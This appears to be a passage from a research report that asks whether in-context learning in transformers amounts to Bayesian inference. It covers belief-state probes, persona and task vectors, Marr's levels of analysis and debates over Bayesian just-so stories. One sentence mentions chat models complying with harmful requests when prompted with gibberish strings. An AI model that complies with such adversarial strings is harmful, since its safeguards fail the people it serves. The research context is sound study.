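These small networks track posteriors far more accurately than the language models in the coin-flip tests described earlier. Researchers trained them on huge numbers of sequences from the same kind of source used in testing, so the networks only had to learn a good approximation to Bayes' rule. The results show that transformers can compute a posterior with attention, feed-forward blocks and mixtures of vectors, but they don't show that training on ordinary text produces the same calculation.

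Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open language models without training them further. They wrote the output of 40 hidden Markov models as strings of the letters F, Q and V, and gave the language models 20,000 letters at a time. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

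Some of this accuracy came from simpler information. For most of the sources, probes also did surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before it, or on no other letter. But the probes usually did better on the real sequences, by roughly as much as the theory predicted.

Balcells and colleagues then changed the activations at the last ten letters to represent a different belief state. When they did this in the last third of the layers, the models' predictions shifted to match the new belief, sometimes as accurately as the unmodified models' predictions matched the original text. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, a belief state contains a next-token prediction, so the intervention might work only by changing that prediction. They also chose sources that the models could already predict well.

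This is the best evidence that the belief-state results extend to language models, but the conditions were very different from those of a persona prompt. The models needed thousands of letters to learn an unfamiliar source, while Llama-3.1-70B began to match the ruthless character after a few answers, presumably because it could draw on similar characters in its training data.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used a source that is easier to learn. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and after about 100 numbers its forecast resembled that distribution. The activations in the second-to-last layer traced one smooth curve as the mean varied and another as the spread varied. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700 after 1,000 numbers, the forecast soon centred on the new mean, but it became much wider and took about 300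 tokens to return to the correct width. The temporary widening looks like uncertainty about what had changed.

Strictly speaking, these curves map forecasts of the next number, although Sarfati and colleagues call them a geometry of posteriors. After a Bayesian has seen 1,000 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, the posterior for the mean has a standard deviation of about 3, while the forecast for the next number still has a standard deviation of about 100. The position on the curve shows the best guess of the mean but hardly anything about how uncertain that guess is.

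The curvature matters for steering. Moving the activations halfway along a straight line from the 300 cluster to the 700 cluster gave a forecast centred on 500, but much too wide. Moving along the curve kept the width closer to 100. The researchers were aiming for a normal distribution around 500, so they treat the straight-line result as a failure. But a Bayesian who thought 300 and 700 equally likely would also have a wide forecast, with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. That forecast would have two peaks, so the shape of the model's forecast, as well as its width, would show whether moving along the straight line makes the model uncertain between 300 and 700 or just distorts its output.

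Yan and colleagues looked for their two modes in 12 language models with up to 8 billion parameters, using tasks such as translation and antonyms. With more examples, the activations moved towards the correct task vector. When they applied an unnatural transformation to the tasks' inputs or answers, the activations stayed nearly at right angles to the task vectors. The results were similar across models, with Gemma-3-4B as an exception.

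They also tested personas, with data from the same source that Bigelow and colleagues used. Each prompt listed up to 128 statements by one of three characters and ended with "Another statement about myself:". At layer 6 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the coefficient for the correct character rose from 1/3 with no statements to 0.95 with 128, while the other two fell almost to zero. A similar test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same pattern.

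We would expect this rise if the coefficients represent a posterior, but nobody knows the correct posterior for these characters. If each statement were only four times as likely under the right character as under the others, an exact posterior would give the right character a probability above 0.95 after three statements. The three coefficients must add up to 1 and none represents the ordinary assistant, so they can't measure how far the model has moved from its default character.

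Other explanations are also more plausible for these prompts than for the ruthless-character test, because the prompts listed the characters' own statements rather than Yes and No answers to a balanced set. Similar words and topics could therefore have moved the activations towards the right vector. Yan and colleagues changed the coefficients in their small networks, but they only observed the activations in the language models and left steering with mixtures of persona vectors to future work.

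## Whether the accounts compete or describe different levels

The attention head in the example with A, B and C copied earlier tokens, and its forecast exactly matched the Bayesian one, so copying and latent inference are both correct descriptions of that head. Whether both can be correct for a language model depends on what each account claims. Cognitive scientists have had much the same argument about the human mind.

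### Marr's three levels

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels at which to study any system that processes information. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The *computational level* concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and procedures that approximate this solution. The *implementation level* concerns how a physical system carries out those procedures.

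One of Marr's examples was a cash register. The total shouldn't depend on the order in which a cashier enters the items, and requirements like this imply that the machine must add. It could add in decimal or binary, which is a matter of algorithm, and use gears or a chip, which is a matter of implementation. In a language model, researchers usually count the weights and activations as the implementation, rather than the chips.

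Explanations at the computational level can make predictions without any knowledge of the network. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is common text, even on tasks where how common it is shouldn't matter. When GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if there were 30 letters but only 17% if there were 29, presumably because people write "30" more often.

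The five accounts fit Marr's levels roughly as follows:

| Account | Most natural level | Why the placing is disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Latent inference | Computational | It becomes algorithmic if it claims that the network stores and updates a posterior |
| Copying | Algorithmic for the rule, implementation for the heads | Ku and colleagues list induction heads under implementation |
| Task vector | Algorithmic, as a representation | The heads that build the vector belong to the implementation |
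| Gradient step | Algorithmic | The error it reduces is part of the problem, and it may be a way of doing inference |
| Persona direction | Algorithmic, as a representation | It includes no procedure for moving along the direction |

*Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) places research on a network's parts mainly at the implementation level and experiments with prompts at the computational level, with the two meeting at the algorithmic level. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats explanations of a model's behaviour as covering both the algorithmic and implementation levels. Ku and colleagues note that neural networks blur the line between those two levels. For instance, a persona direction is both a fact about activations and a way of representing character.

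Some behaviour may have no explanation at the computational level. Ku and colleagues mention that researchers who model the mind with neural networks have argued this about many aspects of human behaviour. A plausible example in language models is a chat model complying with harmful requests when given certain gibberish strings, because complying doesn't seem to solve any prediction problem that the strings pose.

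### When two accounts compete

In *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, a defence of Bayesian models of the mind, Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) imagine two models of bird flight, one based on aerodynamics and the other on the muscles and bones of the wing. Both predict how birds fly, but Griffiths and colleagues see no obvious reason to reject whichever fits the data less well. The aerodynamic model competes with other accounts of what wings have to do, and the anatomical model competes with other accounts of how they do it. A correct mechanistic model should usually fit better anyway, because it also captures how the mechanism falls short of the ideal.

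Accounts at different levels can still contradict each other, so using both is reasonable only as long as they are compatible. If a physicist's model implied that a swan could take off from a standing start, and a biologist's implied that its muscles were too weak, at least one of the models would be wrong.

A more useful criterion is that two accounts compete when they predict different outputs for some prompt, or different effects of some intervention on the network. Literal copying and latent inference therefore compete on the ruthless-character test, where copying predicts that the model will match the character on only half the questions. A task vector that encodes a single best guess competes with latent inference when the examples are ambiguous, but a mixture of task vectors weighted by the tasks' posterior probabilities does not. A gradient step competes with Bayesian inference when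 examples are repeated, unless its size adapts correctly.

Interventions can distinguish between accounts that predict the same outputs. Suppose two networks forecast coin flips. One stores a weight for each of many possible coins, from always tails to always heads, and updates every weight after each flip. The other counts heads and tails and adds one to each count. After one head and three tails, both give heads a probability of 0.33, and their forecasts also match after any other sequence. If a researcher disables every stored coin that favours tails, the first network's forecast rises to 0.61, but the second has no such coins to disable. A claim that a particular network works in one of these ways could therefore be wrong even if the network's forecasts matched it perfectly.

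An account can compete with others only if it is specific. The persona-direction account is vague enough to fit almost any theory of updating, and some of the apparent agreement between the accounts comes from this kind of vagueness.

Accounts that don't compete can also explain different parts of a model's behaviour. Ku and colleagues point out that a Bayesian model is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the system's departures from it show what accounts at other levels need to explain. For example, latent inference doesn't predict order effects when the source is stable, but the way transformers encode position explains many of them.

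### Three claims that go by the name Bayesian

"The model does Bayesian inference" can mean at least three things, and different findings would refute each of them.

| Claim | Mechanistic finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| *Output claim*: the outputs match those of Bayesian inference | A mechanism that forces outputs no posterior would give, such as a head that always favours recent examples when order is irrelevant |
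| *Representation claim*: the activations contain quantities that play the role of a posterior | Changing these quantities leaves the forecasts unchanged, or prompts that require different posteriors produce the same activations |
| *Procedure claim*: the computation combines a prior with a likelihood | A circuit that calculates the forecast directly, with nothing that corresponds to separate hypotheses |

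Finding a copying head in a model can't refute the claim that the model's outputs match Bayesian inference, since some copying heads produce Bayesian forecasts. A mechanism is evidence against that claim only if its outputs differ from Bayesian ones. The martingale violations described earlier are more direct evidence, at least against exact Bayesian inference in the models tested.

A successful probe is not enough to establish the representation claim. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (Wu, 2026) describes two simple systems given a task that either leaves every binary digit unchanged or flips every one, and a single example reveals which. Both systems store the correct probability that the digits flip and report it when asked, but only one uses it to answer new questions. The other always leaves the digit unchanged. A probe would find the same posterior in both. The experiments on small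 transformers are better evidence, because changing the mixture of task vectors also changed the forecasts.

In another of Wu's examples, two systems answer correctly when a researcher writes the right setting into their memory, but only one can work out that setting from an example. Similarly, steering with a persona vector built from instructions can make a model ruthless even if ruthless examples do so through a different mechanism. Hendel and colleagues' task vectors largely avoid this problem because they come from the model's own processing of examples.

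*Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) gives a definition strict enough to test the claim that a model's procedure is Bayesian. A Bayesian algorithm must store priors as probability distributions, estimate likelihoods from incoming data, multiply the two, and do this for at least some alternative hypotheses. The induction head that copied B and C does none of this. Multiplication might be hard to recognise in a real network, because adding log odds has the same effect. A better test would look for a component that acts as the prior. Changing that component should shift the log odds between two hypotheses by the same amount after every prompt, without altering the effect of each example.

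Griffiths and colleagues think an algorithm can approximate Bayesian inference without looking Bayesian. They cite a model in which people remember past cases and activate each one according to its similarity to what they now see. The remembered cases act like samples from a prior, and similarity acts like a likelihood, but these terms appear only in the proof that the method works. The method closely resembles copying by meaning. This resemblance shows that a language model's outputs can approximate Bayesian inference even when its procedure isn't Bayesian, but not that any particular head has the right measure of similarity.

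### The charge of just-so stories

The dispute in psychology was largely about whether Bayesian models explain anything. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?*, Jones and Love (2011) objected to explaining behaviour from rational principles alone, and compared this approach to behaviourism, which also set mechanisms aside. In their view, Bayes' rule itself is trivial, and the important assumptions are in the set of hypotheses and the methods of approximation. They also argued that researchers rarely based their assumptions about the environment on measurements, and that many Bayesian models restated existing mechanistic theories. They wanted researchers to develop Bayesian and mechanistic models together.

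Chater, Goodman and colleagues (2011), in *The imaginary fundamentalists*, replied that the criticism would be a necessary correction if anyone held the view it described. They wrote that Bayesian cognitive science was already deeply concerned with algorithms and representations.

Bowers and Davis argued that researchers could choose priors, likelihoods and goals to make almost any behaviour look optimal. For example, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson explained why moving objects can appear slower at low contrast with a prior that most things move slowly, which counts for more when the view is poor. They acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the prior. Later experiments found that fast objects can appear faster at low contrast, and Stocker and Simoncelli replied that a prior that increased at high speeds could also fit that result.

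In another example, from football, goalkeepers save the most penalties when they wait to see where the ball is going, but they nearly always jump early. Bar-Eli and colleagues suggested that jumping early is optimal if goalkeepers also care about how they feel afterwards, because conceding a goal feels worse to a goalkeeper who didn't jump. Bowers and Davis pointed out that if goalkeepers had waited, researchers could have called that optimal too.

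Griffiths and colleagues answered by distinguishing a framework from a model. Neither the Bayesian framework nor the neural-network framework can be refuted, but a model with a stated prior and likelihood can. They argued that other models contain just as many adjustable assumptions, which are less visible. For instance, some neural-network models of reading use the logarithm of a word's frequency because it fits the data. Researchers can also constrain a prior by measuring it. Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected real-world data on the quantities people had to predict and derived their priors from it.

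Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, replied that they had never accused Bayesian models of having more freedom than other models. They were concerned that a different prior might fit equally well, in which case a good fit is little evidence for the prior the researcher chose. They also doubted that a detailed account of the optimal solution is worth much if the mind uses some other algorithm, since any method that works reasonably well will give similar answers.

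### Priors that researchers can control

Researchers can't choose the experiences that give a person expectations about speed, but they can choose what a network trains on. In the experiments with biased dice, for example, the training data fixed the possible sources and how common each one was, so the researchers could calculate the correct posterior in advance. A network whose predictions differed from it would have counted against the Bayesian account. The objection that priors can be chosen to fit any behaviour therefore fails in such cases.

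The same method could test the account of the ruthless character. Researchers could train two otherwise identical networks, one on data in which the character wrote 1% of the documents and the other on data in which it wrote 10%. The prior log odds should differ by the logarithm of 11, or 2.40. In the invented calculation earlier in this report, each ruthless answer added 1.39 to the log odds, so the second network should need one or two fewer ruthless answers before it switches. This prediction involves no adjustable prior. However, a network might also learn a rare character less accurately, which would change the likelihoods.

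Commercial models are more like people in this respect. Much of Bowers and Davis's criticism still applies, because the persona selection model doesn't list these models' personas with prior probabilities. Researchers can infer a prior from a model's behaviour, as in the GPT-4 studies that Ku and colleagues describe. But this method assumes that the model does something like Bayesian inference, so it can't also test that assumption.

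Even when researchers control the training data, they can still describe a network that extrapolates beyond its training tasks as Bayesian by assuming a broader prior. If they choose that prior only after seeing the result, they are doing what Bowers and Davis objected to.

### Bayesian inference about strategies

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, tried to predict when a network will behave as if it had the broader prior. They trained transformers on drawing balls from urns, linear regression, and a classification task. In the urn problem, each of D urns contains several types of ball in fixed proportions, and each training sequence consists of draws from one urn.

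Wurgaft and colleagues compare the transformers with two Bayesian strategies. A *memorising predictor* considers only the D urns in the training data, and a *generalising predictor* allows for every possible urn. These correspond respectively to retrieval and extrapolation in the research on task-vector geometry.

With more urns in the training data, the transformers memorised less and generalised more. At intermediate numbers of urns, longer training moved them back towards memorising. Memorising almost always predicts the training data better, so why a network would ever generalise needs explaining.

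The explanation that Wurgaft and colleagues propose is a trade-off between loss and complexity. The memorising predictor has the lower loss, but it has to store every urn. They model the transformer's output as a weighted average:

output = p · memorising forecast + (1 − p) · generalising forecast

The log odds that correspond to p are

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

Here N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔK is how much more complex it is. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data for each predictor with several programs and took the smallest result, then raised it to a fitted power, β. Simpler predictors therefore start with a higher prior, and evidence from training gradually favours the one with the lower loss. (The belief equation for persona prompts also contains the term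 γN^(1−α), but N there is the number of examples in a prompt.)

With invented values of γ = 1, α = 0.5, ΔL = 0.1 and ΔK = 5, the weight p on memorising is 0.05 after 400 steps, 0.5 after 2,500 and 0.99 after 10,000. If more urns doubled ΔK to 10, p would take four times as many steps, 10,000, to reach 0.5.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only α, β and γ, using the outputs of networks from some of the training conditions and never using the weights. The equation predicted the transformers' outputs very well across 72 sets of results that varied in feed-forward width, context length and number of dimensions, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, average agreement of 0.92 for classification and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for urns.

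Some of this accuracy would be easy to achieve, because in many conditions one of the two predictors already matches the transformer closely. Predicting the balance between them is harder, but the correlation between the calculated p and the transformer's relative closeness to the two predictors was 0.98 or 0.99 in all three problems. The equation also correctly implied that the training time to return to memorising would grow faster than the number of tasks, although the predicted times were inaccurate in the last two cases.

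These results partly answer the charge of just-so stories. Other research supports the assumptions about simplicity and the rate of learning, and removing them made the predictions worse. Wurgaft and colleagues think the useful question is under what assumptions in-context learning is Bayesian. That question is useful only if the assumptions could turn out to be false, as theirs could. They describe the link between the length of a compressed program and the difficulty of building it into a transformer as a crucial limitation.

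#### Training and prompting are different kinds of updating

In this account, training changes the probability of each strategy, and the prompt changes the probability of each urn within a strategy. The weight p depends only on N and D, so it stays the same however surprising the prompt is. The equation could therefore fit a network's behaviour perfectly even if the network never compares the two strategies while processing the prompt.

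The dice from the previous section show what difference this makes. Suppose a network has p = 0.9 after training, and its prompt shows 90 sixes in 100 rolls, when the closest known die rolls a six 60% of the time. The memorising forecast for another six is 0.60, and the generalising forecast is 91/106, or 0.86. With p fixed, the network gives a six a probability of 0.63. A Bayesian model that started with p = 0.9 but updated it on the prompt would give the known dice almost no weight and forecast about 0.86. By the criterion above, these two Bayesian accounts compete. Wurgaft and colleagues modelled only sequences from tasks in the training data, where the difference would be much harder to see.

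Their fit also supports only the claim about outputs. The equation would fit equally well whether a transformer averages the outputs of two separate circuits or has one circuit that behaves like the average.

### Where the hypotheses come from

Bayes' rule redistributes probability among hypotheses that are already available. Wu argues that it therefore can't explain how a learner came to have them. In one example, which Wu takes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green than blue or violet. A rule for updating describes the change in confidence, but the person already had to understand the three colours. Wu is mainly concerned with how people acquire the idea of causation, and allows that a larger theory could add an account of how learners construct new hypotheses.

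Ruthless answers in the context, however many there are, can't raise the probability of a character that the network can't represent. The latent-inference account usually attributes its hypotheses to training, without describing how training produces them.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain more, because they predict when a network will act as if it had learned the whole family of urns rather than a list of urns. But they supplied the memorising and generalising predictors themselves, and their equation describes how training favours one over the other without explaining how the network learns either.

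The mechanistic accounts can describe how a network represents characters, which Bayes' rule leaves out. If a network represents ruthlessness and patience as separate directions, it could combine them to represent a ruthless but patient teacher even if no such character appeared in its training text, whereas a network that stored only a list of complete characters couldn't. Researchers could test this by training a small network on text by characters with known traits, leaving out certain combinations, and then giving it a few lines by a character with one of the missing combinations. If the network predicted that character's next lines correctly, they could remove the direction for one of the two traits and check whether the network failed to predict the new character but still predicted the familiar ones.
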